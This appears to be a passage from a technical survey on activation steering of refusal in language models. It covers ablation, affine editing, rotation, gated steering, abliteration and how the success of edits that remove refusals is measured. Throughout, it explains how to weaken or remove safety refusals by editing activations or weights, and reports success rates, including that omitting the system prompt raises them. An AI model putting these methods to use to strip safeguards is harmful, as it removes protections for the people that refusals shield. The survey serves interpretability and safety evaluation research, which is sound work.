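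They then ablated the chosen direction at every layer and token position while the model processed 100 new harmful instructions. Ablating it at only one layer would have let later layers write it back into the residual stream. They also added the full difference-in-means vector at a single layer while the model processed 100 harmless instructions, which shifts the average harmless activation to the average harmful one. In all 13 models, ablating the direction reduced refusals of harmful instructions, and adding the vector made the model refuse harmless ones. Weight orthogonalization can make the removal permanent.

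*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) explains why researchers use both edits. Addition tests whether a direction is sufficient to produce a behaviour, and ablation gives evidence that it is necessary. Neither test is conclusive. Many directions could disturb a model into unusual behaviour if the push is large enough, and ablation could stop refusals by damaging the model so badly that it can't write sentences. Such damage is less of a concern here because Arditi and colleagues found little change in the models' other abilities. Even so, ablation shows only that refusal fails when the component is zero, a value the model may rarely encounter.

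Later layers are also a problem for addition. In *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025) compare addition and ablation to a proportional controller, which corrects a system in proportion to its current error, like a heater that runs harder the colder the room gets. Such a controller leaves a lasting error if something keeps disturbing the system, as an open window would. In steering, the error is the gap between the average activations of the prompts being steered and the target averages. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues tracked this gap through the layers of Qwen2.5-3B and of a 150-layer model with random weights. Under proportional correction, the part of the gap that pointed in its original direction shrank but settled above zero. A second term that accumulates past errors removed this remainder but overshot first, and a third term that responds to the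 error's rate of change reduced the overshoot. The comparison fits addition better than it fits the ablation in the 13-model experiment, because that ablation resets the component to exactly zero at every layer.

### Setting the component to a reference value

Ablation treats a component of zero as the absence of refusal. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, argue that this assumption is usually wrong, since typical activations lie far from the origin. Suppose that the average harmless activation has a component of 1 along *r* and the average harmful one has a component of 2. Ablating *h* takes its component from 2 to 0, a full unit past the harmless average. Affine editing removes the component and then puts the reference value back:

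*h* − (*r*·*h*)*r* + 1*r* = (0.8, −0.6) + (0.6, 0.8) = (1.4, 0.2).

"Affine" means linear apart from a constant, which here is the reference value. The full method also has an adjustable setting, where 0 gives each activation the harmless average's component and 1 gives it the harmful average's. In the toy example, a setting of 0.5 gives every activation a component of 1.5, whatever it had before.

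Marshall and colleagues wanted the steering setting alone to determine whether the model refuses. Addition can't achieve this because it ignores how much of the component is already present. In Llama-3-8B, adding the vector made the model refuse a harmless request for career advice, but at a setting of 0, which is the same as no steering, the model still refused a harmful request. Under affine editing, it refused both requests at a setting of 1 and neither at 0. Across ten models, refusals generally depended less on the prompt under affine editing than under addition. The control was imperfect, and settings slightly outside the range from 0 to 1 worked best. The researchers edited a single layer near the middle of each model, which they chose by inspecting results. A poor choice of layer either had no effect or produced nonsense.

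The reference value matters when it is large compared with the gap between the two averages. If the harmless average has a component of 0.05 and the harmful one 2, ablation and affine editing give almost the same result. If the components are 10 and 11, ablation moves a harmful activation 11 units to close a gap of 1, and it moves harmless activations 10 units when they should not move at all. Marshall and colleagues found something like this in Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent network, which carries information forward in a running state instead of using attention. Ablation made it output digits and fragments of words, while affine editing left its text readable. They inspected the activations and found that ablation was a much stronger edit in this network than in Llama 2.

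In *Centered Ablation*, Dang and Ngo (2026) found that the problem also affects ordinary chat models when the edit comes after the last layer. Plain ablation made Gemma-2-9B repeat itself endlessly on half of its prompts. It had too little effect on Llama-3.2-3B, which still began 86% of its answers to harmful requests with a refusal.

They trace both failures to a large component that last-layer activations share across all prompts. If harmless activations cluster around (0, 5), that point has a component of 4 along *r*, so ablation moves it to (−2.4, 1.8) even though it represents harmless prompts. The overlap between *r* and the shared direction (0, 1) is 0.8. Because *r* has length 1, a large overlap also leaves less of *r* to represent the difference between harmful and harmless requests.

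Affine editing with a reference value of 4 would leave (0, 5) where it is. Dang and Ngo instead correct the direction. Subtracting the shared part from (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0.6, 0), which becomes (1, 0) when scaled back to length 1. Ablating along (1, 0) also leaves (0, 5) unchanged. The two methods differ for a longer harmless activation such as (0, 6), whose component along *r* is 4.8. Affine editing moves it by 0.8 units, while the corrected ablation doesn't move it. But the corrected direction keeps only √(1 − 0.8²), or 60%, of the original gap between harmful and harmless activations, so its effect on refusals is weaker.

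The experiments showed the same trade-off. In models with a high overlap, the share of answers to harmless prompts that changed was 39 to 46 percentage points higher with affine editing than with the corrected ablation, although affine editing also had a stronger effect on harmful prompts. The corrected ablation also reduced the share of repetitive outputs in Gemma-2-9B from 50% to 1%. These results show that a reference value alone doesn't protect harmless text at every layer. They don't contradict the results of Marshall and colleagues, who edited layers near the middle.

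### Removing a concept or reversing it

Reflection moves an activation twice as far along *r* as ablation does. If harmful activations average 2 along *r* and harmless ones average −2, ablation moves a typical harmful activation to 0, between the two groups, while reflection moves it to −2, among the harmless ones. If the averages were 2 and 1, as in the affine example, neither edit would move it among the harmless activations.

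Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026), in *Refusal Beyond a Single Direction*, compared difference in means with iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which repeatedly trains a linear classifier and removes the direction it used, so the next classifier has to use another. They used INLP both for projection, which removes the components along the classifiers' directions, much as ablation does for one direction, and for counterfactual flipping, which moves those components to the other side. Projected activations ended up between the harmful and harmless clusters, while flipped ones ended up in the opposite cluster. Rocchetti and Ferrara suggest the model may therefore represent the absence of a concept differently from its opposite.

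The positions of the edited activations are only weak evidence for this. An ablated activation falls between the clusters whenever zero lies between their averages, regardless of what the model does with it afterwards. A difference in the model's behavior after the two edits would be stronger evidence. Still, the distinction matters when interpreting ablation, because a model without a "harmful" signal may not behave like one that has received a clear "harmless" signal.

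### Changing the angle and keeping the length

Addition changes an activation's length as well as its angle. With α = 1, *h* turns from 27° to 18° away from *r* and grows from 2.24 to 3.16. Rotation separates these effects. Let *v* be the remainder scaled to length 1, and let γ be the desired cosine of the angle between the edited activation and *r*. The edited activation is then

‖*h*‖(γ*r* + √(1 − γ²)*v*).

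For *h*, *v* is (0.8, −0.6), and rotation with γ = 0.6 gives (2.24, 0). Addition with α = −1.25 gives (1.25, 0), which points in the same direction but is shorter, so comparing the two results shows whether length matters.

In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) ran such comparisons for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity on seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. For each model and dataset, they took the difference in means from 256 pairs of contrasting completions and edited the layer three-quarters of the way through the model.

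They first tested where the information about a concept lies by training classifiers on the original activations, on activations scaled to length 1, and on the lengths alone. Scaling hardly changed the accuracy, and the classifiers trained only on lengths did little better than guessing. Nearly all the readable information about these concepts is therefore in the angle, which supports the main assumption behind rotation methods.

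Many of those methods also assume that an edit should preserve an activation's length, but Aparin and Gaintseva's results give less support to this assumption. They compared rotation with addition, choosing a separate strength for each token so that both edits reached the same angle. At high strengths, rotation often raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, much more than addition did. It also often caused larger losses on a test of general knowledge. When they made the rotated activations 1.2 times as long, with γ at 0.7, perplexity fell by a factor of about 1.8. The measures of the concept changed by no more than about 2.5 percentage points across the lengths they tried.

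Their proposed explanation is that a fixed length leaves less room for everything else the activation has to represent. If an activation has length 1 and is at right angles to *r*, rotating it to γ = 0.7 shrinks its orthogonal part from 1 to 0.71. Reaching the same angle by addition leaves that part at 1 and increases the activation's total length to 1.40.

Extra room seems to be an incomplete explanation. Llama and Qwen layers rescale an activation to a standard size before processing it, so making the activation 1.2 times as long barely changes the next layer's input. The extra length can matter only because later layers add to the residual stream, and the same additions turn a longer vector by a smaller angle. Extra length may therefore help by making the activation's direction harder for later layers to change.

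Stability depended on more than activation length. Adding a fixed vector to every token and then restoring the original length gave much the same results as adding it without restoring the length. Rotating every activation by the same angle also preserved length, but it raised perplexity far more at high strengths. The two length-preserving edits differed in how the change in angle varied from token to token. Aparin and Gaintseva didn't test refusal, and they edited only one layer in each model, so a different balance of angle and length may suit refusal directions.

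### Editing only when a condition holds

Ablation is somewhat selective because it barely changes activations with a small component along the direction, while addition is not selective. Conditional methods use a test to determine which activations to edit, or how strongly.

Conditional activation steering (CAST) intervenes only when an activation's cosine similarity to a vector for the relevant kind of prompt exceeds a threshold. With *r* as that vector and a threshold of 0.8, CAST would edit *h*, whose cosine is 0.89, but not (−0.2, 1.4), whose cosine is 0.71.

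In *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026) replace this switch with a gate between 0 and 1 for each token at each edited layer. A logistic regression estimates the probability that the token's activation belongs with the unwanted content, and that probability is the gate. The edited activation is a weighted average of the original and the fully steered version, with the gate as the weight on the steered version. If full steering moves an activation 2 units, a gate of 0.9 moves it 1.8 units. They trained the gates on 32 toxic and 32 neutral sentences, and averaged the activations over each sentence because nobody had labelled which words were toxic.

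They compared this method, DSAS, with CAST, MERA and AlphaSteer. MERA scales the edit by the activation's distance from a classifier's boundary. AlphaSteer learns a transformation that calculates a shift from each activation, with a constraint meant to leave harmless activations unchanged. For each method, they chose the settings that reduced toxicity most without raising perplexity by more than 5% or lowering accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, by more than 3%. The table lists the text's toxicity first and MMLU accuracy second, both in percent.

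| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 25.5 / 60.8 | 18.5 / 53.1 | 29.4 / 74.2 |
| Addition to every token | 13.7 / 60.0 | 4.5 / 51.8 | 14.2 / 73.1 |
| CAST | 11.5 / 59.1 | 14.1 / 53.1 | 11.1 / 74.3 |
| MERA | 13.2 / 59.3 | 4.6 / 52.2 | 15.3 / 72.1 |
| AlphaSteer | 11.4 / 60.0 | 6.9 / 52.9 | 16.3 / 72.7 |
| Addition with DSAS | 8.6 / 59.8 | 3.5 / 51.8 | 9.8 / 73.0 |

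The gate lowered toxicity more than plain addition did in all three models, with almost no difference in MMLU accuracy. The improvement was about 5 points in the smaller Qwen model but only 1 in Gemma, where plain addition already worked well. CAST did nearly as well as DSAS in the larger Qwen model without lowering MMLU accuracy. In Gemma it also preserved accuracy but removed only about a quarter of the toxicity. AlphaSteer and MERA did no better than plain addition in some models, so making an edit conditional doesn't guarantee an improvement.

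Another experiment shows more directly how the gate preserves a model's responses to unrelated text. Researchers steered a model away from bananas and then gave it the beginning of a story about an old man and his two sons. With ungated addition, the continuation turned into a discussion of programming, whereas with DSAS the model continued with a story about an old man and his children. DSAS also requires an extra set of neutral examples and a classifier that can recognise the unwanted content. If the classifier can't tell the two kinds of text apart, DSAS steers all text to a similar degree.

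*Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering* applies conditional versions of affine editing and reflection to honesty instead of refusal. Both change a token's activation only if it falls on the misaligned side of a linear boundary. Affine editing moves the activation to a target value, and reflection moves it to its mirror image on the other side of the boundary.

### Reducing refusals of harmless requests

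A safety-trained model may refuse a question about making a realistic prop knife for a play because it resembles a dangerous request. Weakening the refusal direction would reduce such mistakes, but it would also weaken the refusals that developers want to keep. Partial orthogonalization targets the mistaken refusals without testing each prompt first. It computes a false-refusal vector as the average activation for harmless but suspicious-looking requests minus the average for plainly harmless ones. It also computes a true-refusal vector from harmful and plainly harmless requests. It then removes the false-refusal vector's component along the true-refusal vector and ablates what is left.

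Suppose the false-refusal vector is (2, 1) and the true-refusal vector points along (0.6, 0.8). Subtracting the false-refusal vector's component along the true-refusal vector leaves (0.8, −0.6). Ablating an activation along this direction can't change its component along the true-refusal vector. For example, an activation of (3, −1) becomes (0.6, 0.8), and its true-refusal component stays at 1.

Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, tested partial orthogonalization and four methods based on adding a vector, using four models with up to 8 billion parameters. They included harmful requests with refusals in the training data for the four vector-adding methods, so that all five methods had information about which refusals to preserve. The table shows the results for partial orthogonalization, as percentages before and after the edit. The harmless prompts come from a benchmark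 that they didn't use for training. The safety scores come from a classifier that judges whether responses are harmful. In the last column, the harmful requests follow a jailbreak, a text written to get around a model's safeguards.

| Model | Harmless prompts answered | Safe on harmful requests | Safe on jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 43 → 100 | 97 → 94 | 55 → 30 |
| Qwen 7B | 52 → 87 | 88 → 93 | 60 → 48 |
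| Llama 3B | 64 → 92 | 95 → 96 | 92 → 83 |
| Gemma 2B | 35 → 55 | 92 → 96 | 60 → 50 |

The first two columns show that the method greatly increased the number of harmless requests the models answered, while safety on plain harmful requests fell slightly or improved. Accuracy on tests of knowledge and mathematics changed by at most 4 points. But all four models became easier to jailbreak, as they did with every other method Goyal and Daumé tried. Across the 20 combinations of model and method, safety on jailbreaks fell by 5 to 30 points.

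The geometry guarantees only that the edit preserves the component along one measured true-refusal vector, at the point where the edit is applied. Goyal and Daumé computed that vector from undisguised harmful requests. A jailbreak can make a harmful request resemble a harmless one, and the model may then refuse it using some of the same features that cause it to refuse the prop-knife question. If so, removing those features would reduce both kinds of refusal.

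## How success is measured and what rates have been found

The usual measure of an edit that weakens refusals is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the edited model answers. The rate depends on what counts as an answer. In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, Akar (2026) steered Gemma-2-2B away from refusing 22 harmful requests. At one steering strength, 20 of the 22 responses contained no refusal phrase, a success rate of 91%. A classifier from the HarmBench test suite identified harmful compliance in only 11 of the same responses, or 50%.

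### Matching refusal phrases

The simplest test searches each response for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI" and counts the response as a success if it finds none. But steering too strongly can damage the model's language, and a response that repeats one word until it reaches the length limit would also count as a success. Xu and colleagues caution that their own phrase-based results are open to this error.

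*Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) compared phrase matching with an independent judge on 160 responses from a test of steering towards refusal. Of the 47 responses that phrase matching labelled as refusals, 46 were refusals, but it missed 34 of the 80 refusals in the sample. Some of the missed refusals objected to the request without using a stock phrase, for example by calling it a harmful stereotype. Agreement with the judge was 78% overall but only 60% and 50% at the two highest steering strengths, where much of the text was repetitive. Half the responses at each strength were refusals by design, so phrase matching would score 50% even if it never detected a refusal.

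Phrase matching can also count too many refusals. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Young (2026) used abliteration to remove refusals from ten open models, editing their weights mostly along refusal directions. Over full responses, matching against a list of 33 phrases gave a refusal rate 8.4 percentage points higher than WildGuard, a model trained to recognise refusals, mainly because long, compliant answers often contained a disclaimer near the end. When Young searched only the first 100 tokens, the two average rates differed by 0.5 points, but the gap for a single edited model was still 7 points on average, in either direction. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, fell from 0.73 on the unedited models to about 0.4 on the edited ones. A phrase list that works well on ordinary models may therefore be less reliable on edited ones.

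### Asking a judge model

Another language model can instead read each response and answer a question about it. Arditi and colleagues used Llama Guard 2, which detects harmful content, to label responses as safe or unsafe. It labels both garbled text and refusals as safe. Garbled text therefore doesn't inflate the success rate, but the label alone doesn't show whether an edit failed to stop refusals or broke the model. Arditi and colleagues also report a phrase-based refusal score.

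Xu and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether each response was a relevant answer, whether it was useful, and whether it had language flaws such as repetition, inconsistency or vague paragraphs. Usefulness is the stricter test of success, since a relevant answer may not help the person who asked.

Judges are most accurate at deciding whether the model refused. In *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026), GPT-4o agreed with a human annotator on 248 of 250 responses, and the other two fell between partial and full refusal. Deciding whether a response gives meaningful help is harder. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, two human raters agreed on this 89% of the time. The main judge, Llama-Guard-3-8B, matched their shared verdict on 92 of 97 responses, and all five errors counted a failure as a success. Three other judges had kappas between 0.74 and 0.94, and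 the strictest missed 10 responses that the raters considered compliant. Xu and colleagues report 86.5% agreement between GPT-4 and human judges.

An overall agreement rate can hide errors that affect one method more than another, so using the same judge for every method does not guarantee a fair comparison. For JRE, one of the methods that Xu and colleagues compared with SCAV, GPT-4 rated 70% of LLaMA-2-7B's responses on the StrongREJECT test as useful, but human judges rated only 42% as useful. For SCAV, the figures were 96% and 90%. SCAV's lead was therefore 26 points in GPT-4's ratings and 48 points in the human ratings. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) gives a hypothetical case in which two systems have the same true success rate but measured rates of 60% and 46%, because the judge makes different errors on each.

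The arithmetic is simple. If *s* is the true success rate, the judge will on average report

*s* × (true positive rate) + (1 − *s*) × (false positive rate).

The true positive rate is the share of real successes the judge accepts, and the false positive rate is the share of failures it accepts. If these rates are 90% and 10%, a true success rate of 10% is measured as 18%, and one of 90% is measured as 82%. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that repeated attempts magnify the problem of false positives. If a judge wrongly accepts 5% of failures and its mistakes are independent, ten failed attempts have a 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40% chance of producing at least one apparent success.

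### SCAV on seven open models

Xu and colleagues tested SCAV on seven open models in 2024, using 50 requests from AdvBench and 50 from StrongREJECT. Each cell of the table gives the percentage for AdvBench first, then the one for StrongREJECT. The last three columns are based on GPT-4's judgments.

| Model | No refusal phrase | Language flaws | Relevant answer | Useful answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
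| LLaMA-2-7B | 100 / 98 | 2 / 10 | 96 / 98 | 92 / 96 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 100 / 100 | 0 / 2 | 98 / 100 | 96 / 98 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 100 / 100 | 14 / 8 | 90 / 94 | 82 / 92 |
| Mistral-7B | 100 / 94 | 20 / 20 | 90 / 96 | 84 / 92 |
| Qwen-1.5-7B | 100 / 100 | 26 / 20 | 78 / 86 | 66 / 78 |
| Vicuna-v1.5-7B | 98 / 98 | 12 / 22 | 94 / 86 | 80 / 84 |
| WizardLM-2 | 100 / 100 | 8 / 10 | 96 / 90 | 90 / 88 |
| Average | 99.7 / 98.6 | 11.7 / 13.1 | 91.7 / 92.9 | 84.3 / 89.7 |

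The paper's abstract gives an average success rate of 99.14%, the mean of the two phrase-matching averages. The corresponding figure for useful answers is 87%, so SCAV overcame most refusals in these models by either measure.

The choice of measure changes the comparison between models. All seven score within 2 points of each other on AdvBench when success is measured by phrase matching, but they range from 66% to 96% when it is measured by usefulness. None of Qwen-1.5-7B's 50 AdvBench responses contained a refusal phrase, but only 39 were relevant answers and 33 were useful, while 13 had language flaws. The shift may have damaged this model's text more than the others', or the model may already have been less able to answer. The table doesn't show which explanation is right because it leaves out the quality of the unedited models' answers to ordinary requests.

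GPT-4 may also have missed some flaws. It marked 2% of LLaMA-2-7B's AdvBench responses under SCAV as flawed, whereas human judges marked 12%.

### How test conditions change the rate

A system prompt is text that comes before the user's request and tells the model how to behave. Arditi and colleagues measured how it affects the success rate of removing the refusal direction by weight orthogonalization, using 159 HarmBench requests and the HarmBench classifier. Llama-2 7B's success rate rose from 22.6% with its default system prompt to 79.9% without it. The 13B model's rate rose from 6.9% to 61.0%, and the 70B model's from 4.4% to 62.9%. Qwen 7B's rate changed little, from 79.2% with its prompt to 74.8% without it.

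Llama-2's system prompt contains explicit safety guidelines and Qwen's is minimal, but further tests by Arditi and colleagues suggest that the wording doesn't fully explain the difference. The two model families may also respond differently to system prompts. Anyone who can edit a model's weights can also leave out its system prompt, so the rate measured without it is the better estimate of what a determined attacker could achieve. Measuring with the system prompt is still useful because it shows that instructions can restore many refusals even after someone has removed the refusal direction.

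Results also depend on whether models choose an answer or write one. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) examined vectors meant to make a 7-billion- and a 13-billion-parameter model refuse more. The vectors had a clear effect when the models chose between two written options, one of them a refusal. When the models wrote their own responses, refusal scores on a scale from 0 to 10 changed by −0.36 and 0.10, neither clearly different from zero. A multiple-choice result is therefore weak evidence about the refusals users would see.

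Some published rates also combine several attempts. Xu and colleagues used SCAV on LLaMA-2-13B to help find prompts, then tried them on GPT-4, which gave useful answers to 60% of the AdvBench requests. The figure rose to 84% when they tried prompts from several methods and kept the best result for each request. The 84% figure is a reasonable measure for attackers who can try again, but it isn't comparable with a rate from a single attempt.

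### Combining behaviour and coherence

Researchers can either exclude incoherent responses from the success rate or count them as failures. Khan and colleagues excluded any response that had fewer than five tokens, repeated a token more than 15 times in a row, or was extremely improbable under the unsteered model. At one layer, this removed about 24% of the responses. Suppose that 24 of 100 responses are garbled and 38 show the intended behaviour. Excluding the garbled ones gives a success rate of 38/76, or 50%, among readable responses, while counting them as failures gives a success rate of 38% across all responses.

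*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, a study of how many directions are needed to control refusal, counts incoherent text as a failure. For each response, *M* is 1 if the model refuses and 0 otherwise, and *Q* is 1 if the text is coherent and 0 otherwise. The steerability score is the average of *M* × *Q* when the aim is to induce refusals, and of (1 − *M*) × *Q* when the aim is to suppress them.

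For example, suppose an edit meant to suppress refusals produces 10 refusals, 15 garbled responses and 25 coherent answers. Phrase matching gives a success rate of 40/50, or 80%, while the steerability score is 25/50, or 50%. The two scores have to be multiplied separately for each response. Multiplying the share of responses that aren't refusals (80%) by the share that are coherent, including refusals (70%), would give 56%, which is too high because the garbled responses count towards the first share.

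The paper tests adding directions on 50 harmless requests. For ablation, it uses four sets of 50, some of which include an instruction to refuse everything. Each model responds to each request three times, and a judge model labels each response "Yes", "No" or "Invalid". *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) also tests inducing and suppressing refusals, but reports results as attack success rates, so successful steering produces a high rate on harmful requests and a low rate on harmless ones.

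The steerability score counts a coherent answer as a success even if it is wrong or unhelpful. The judge's instructions are inconsistent about fluent text that doesn't address the question. They first list it as a reason to answer "Invalid", but the final steps limit that label to severe repetition and incoherence. *Genesis Steering* (2026) has a clearer rule, in which the judge chooses among four labels and off-topic or incoherent responses count as neither jailbreaks nor refusals.

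Tests of the model's general abilities can catch other kinds of damage that a quick check of its first token may miss. Young required every edit to have little effect on the model's predictions for the first token of its answers to harmless prompts. The size of that effect had almost no correlation with the loss of ability on five benchmarks (−0.03). A measure covering whole answers correlated more strongly with that loss (−0.48).

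### Random vectors as a control

To control for the size of a shift, experimenters add a random vector of the same length at the same place. This vector is almost orthogonal to the concept vector, so adding it tests the effect of size alone.

In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) steered Qwen3.5-2B from English towards Chinese. The language vector made 99.4% of the characters Chinese, compared with 2.7% for a random vector of equal length. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) applies the same random-vector control to refusals. Three random vectors had no effect when they were shorter than the activations. At a much greater length, one of the three partly broke down the model's refusals, which led to wrong answers in 16 of 30 cases. An experimenter who tested only one random vector could easily have missed this effect.

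That paper also trained a classifier on shuffled labels and steered with the resulting vector. This is a useful second control because the vector comes from real activations but shouldn't represent the concept.

Ablation needs a different control, one that moves the activation as far as ablating the refusal direction does, but in a random direction. If an activation has 1,600 entries, a length of 100 and a component of 40 along the refusal direction, ablating that direction moves it 40 units. Ablating a random direction typically moves it only about 100/√1600 = 2.5 units, so the random edit would look harmless simply because it is small.

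### Sampling error with 50 or 100 requests

Even with a perfect judge, a rate measured on a few requests is uncertain. If the true rate is *p* and the researchers test *n* randomly chosen requests, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a true rate of 50%, this is 7.1 percentage points with 50 requests and 5 points with 100. About 95% of measured rates fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate, or about 14 points for 50 requests and 10 points for 100.

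This formula is misleading near 0% and 100%. If all 50 requests succeed, it gives an error of zero, although the true rate could easily be 95%. The Wilson interval avoids this problem by finding the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result. The table shows 95% Wilson intervals for three test sizes, the largest being the 972 requests Young used.

| Measured rate | 50 requests | 100 requests | 972 requests |
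|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 37–63% | 40–60% | 47–53% |
| 90% | 79–96% | 83–94% | 88–92% |
| 100% | 93–100% | 96–100% | 99.6–100% |

For Qwen-1.5-7B, 33 of 50 answers were useful, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 52–78%. On LLaMA-2-7B, GPT-4 rated 92% of AdvBench responses as useful under SCAV and 86% under the principal-component method. That difference is only three requests, too few to show that SCAV gives more useful answers. The evidence that SCAV produces better-quality text is much stronger, because 2% of its responses had language flaws, compared with 44% under the principal-component method, and that difference is far too large to be sampling error.

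When two methods are tested on the same requests, only the requests where their results differ help show which method works better. If one method succeeds on five requests where the other fails, and the reverse never happens, a split that uneven would still occur by chance one time in 16 if the methods were equally effective. Sampling three responses to each of 50 requests gives less information than testing 150 different requests, because responses to the same request tend to be similar.

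Testing on more requests doesn't remove the variation that comes from fitting the edit. Young's software searches for a good edit by trial and error, starting from random settings. Young reran ten of these searches, on two small Qwen models, with a different random seed. The refusal rate changed by a median of 9.4 points and a maximum of 25.2. Young estimates that the refusal rate from a single search has a standard deviation of about 9 points, while the standard error from sampling 972 requests is at most 1.6 points. If the larger models vary as much, a comparison based on one search per model needs a difference of about 26 points to be clear.

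### Rates on models from 2026

Young's study includes three open models released in 2026. The table gives the percentage of the 972 harmful requests that each model still refused, according to WildGuard. The middle column shows the results of removing a difference-in-means direction from the weights. For the last column, Young first removed the part of that direction shared with the average harmless activation, much as Dang and Ngo do, and kept the rows of the edited weight matrices at about their original lengths.

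| Model | Unedited | Difference in means | Corrected direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 88.5 | 54.6 | 18.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 89.3 | 90.1 | 40.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89.9 | 74.3 | 14.0 |

The plain edit had no effect on Gemma-4-31B's refusals, and the corrected one worked much better in all three models. Young allowed only edits that had a small effect on harmless prompts and stopped each search after a fixed number of trials, so these rates are not a limit on what editing can achieve. Another published edit of Qwen3.8-27B left it refusing only 1.4% of the requests.

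Subtracting these figures from 100 doesn't give the share of requests that received harmful help. Across the edited versions of the study's eight larger models, the HarmBench classifier detected harmful compliance in only 75% of the responses that WildGuard didn't classify as refusals. About two-thirds of the non-refusals from all the edited models reached the 512-token limit, so the judges evaluated only the beginning of what the model would have written.

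The choice of requests can reverse a comparison between two models. On average across three kinds of directional edit, Gemma-4-31B kept 49 points more refusals than Gemma-2-27B on requests for malicious code, but 7 points fewer on four public collections of harmful requests.

### What a sound report of success contains

SCAV succeeded on 100% of AdvBench requests for Qwen-1.5-7B as measured by phrase matching, meaning that none of the 50 responses contained a refusal phrase. GPT-4 rated 33 of the 50 as useful (95% interval 52–78%), and 13 had language flaws. A more informative report of the success rate would include these figures, along with the system prompt, the maximum response length and the number of attempts per request.

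A report needs the same figures for the unedited model, because some models answer many harmful requests without any edit. Mistral-Small-2409, an older model in Young's study, refused only 56% of the 972 requests before editing. A report also needs results for several random vectors of equal length and, if fitting the edit involves chance, for several runs. People should check a sample of the judge's verdicts separately for each model and method, including the edited models, whose output is most likely to be unfamiliar to the judge.

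Finally, researchers should test an edit on requests they didn't use to construct or choose it, and preferably with a different measure too. *Refusal Steering* (2025), for example, uses refusal scores to weight the prompts from which it computes its vectors, so errors in the scores can change the vectors. Young chose edits by counting refusal phrases in responses to one set of requests, then tested them with WildGuard on another. The phrase counts would sometimes have led to a different conclusion. For ARA, an edit that doesn't use a refusal direction, the counts suggested that newer models kept considerably more refusals than older ones, but WildGuard's labels showed little overall difference on the new requests.

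## How a shift reaches the model's answer

Researchers usually add a refusal vector near the middle of a model, so ten or more layers still process the shifted activation before the model chooses its next word. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) points out that one addition to the residual stream changes several kinds of computation, in both attention and the MLPs, which makes its effect hard to isolate.

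### Where attention looks and what it copies

An attention part contains several heads that work in parallel. For each token, a head computes three short vectors: a query, a key and a value. It takes the inner product of the current token's query with the key of every token so far, then converts the results into positive weights that add up to 1. The head then copies information from these tokens to the current one by averaging their values with the weights, multiplying the average by another matrix, and adding the resulting vector to the current token's residual stream.

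Suppose an attention head gives one token a weight of 0.7 and another a weight of 0.3, and experimenters have added the same vector *s* to both. If *c* is what the head copies from *s*, then *s* adds 0.7*c* + 0.3*c* = *c* to the head's output. Weights of 0.2 and 0.8 also give *c*. Because the weights always sum to 1, a vector added to every token changes the head's output by the same amount whatever the individual weights are.

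The vector can also change the attention weights. Each inner product of a query and a key gains three terms: one with *s* only in the query, one with *s* only in the key, and one with *s* in both. The two terms with *s* in the key are the same for every token the head could look at, so they cancel, because the weights depend only on differences between tokens. Only the term with *s* in the query alone can redirect attention. Real models also rescale activations before each attention part and build word order into the queries and keys, which complicates this picture. Still, the algebra gives a reason to expect that a vector added at every token works mostly by changing what heads copy.

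### Tracing a vector through whole answers

*What Drives Representation Steering?*, by Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, tests this on refusals in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. The experimenters used a difference-in-means vector at one layer near the middle of each model. When they subtracted it at every token, the models answered 80–85% of 100 harmful requests, up from 0–4%. When they added it, the models answered only 0–3% of harmless requests, down from almost 100%.

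To find how the vector's effect reaches the model's answer, the experimenters used activation patching, which copies an intermediate result from one run of a model into another. Here the two runs differ only in whether the vector is present. If copying a result from the steered run into the unsteered run moves the prediction toward the steered one, that result carries part of the effect. The experimenters applied this idea to connections, each of which links one component's output to a later component's input. Gemma has 8,790 connections after the edit and Qwen has 195,865, so they estimated each connection's importance from gradients instead of patching them one by one.

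Patching studies have usually examined a single predicted token, but a refusal is a whole answer. Cheng and colleagues therefore had the steered model write an answer, then ran both the steered and unsteered versions on that text. At each position where the two versions preferred different next tokens, they subtracted the score of the unsteered version's choice from the score of the steered version's choice. For example, if the steered version preferred "cannot" and the unsteered one preferred "can", they subtracted the score of "can" from the score of "cannot". They averaged these differences and repeated the procedure on answers written without steering.

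They then kept only the most important connections, a subset researchers call a circuit, and set all the others to their unsteered values. Suppose the score difference is −4 without steering, 6 with it, and 4.5 when only the circuit carries the shift. The circuit then recovers 8.5 of the 10 points, or 85%. Reaching 85% took 900 connections in Gemma, 13,500 in Llama and 16,100 in Qwen, which is 8–11% of the total. The other connections recovered almost nothing on their own.

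The 85% refers to next-token predictions. The circuits come only from prompts where steering worked, so they show how a successful edit reaches the answer but can't explain why an edit fails on other prompts.

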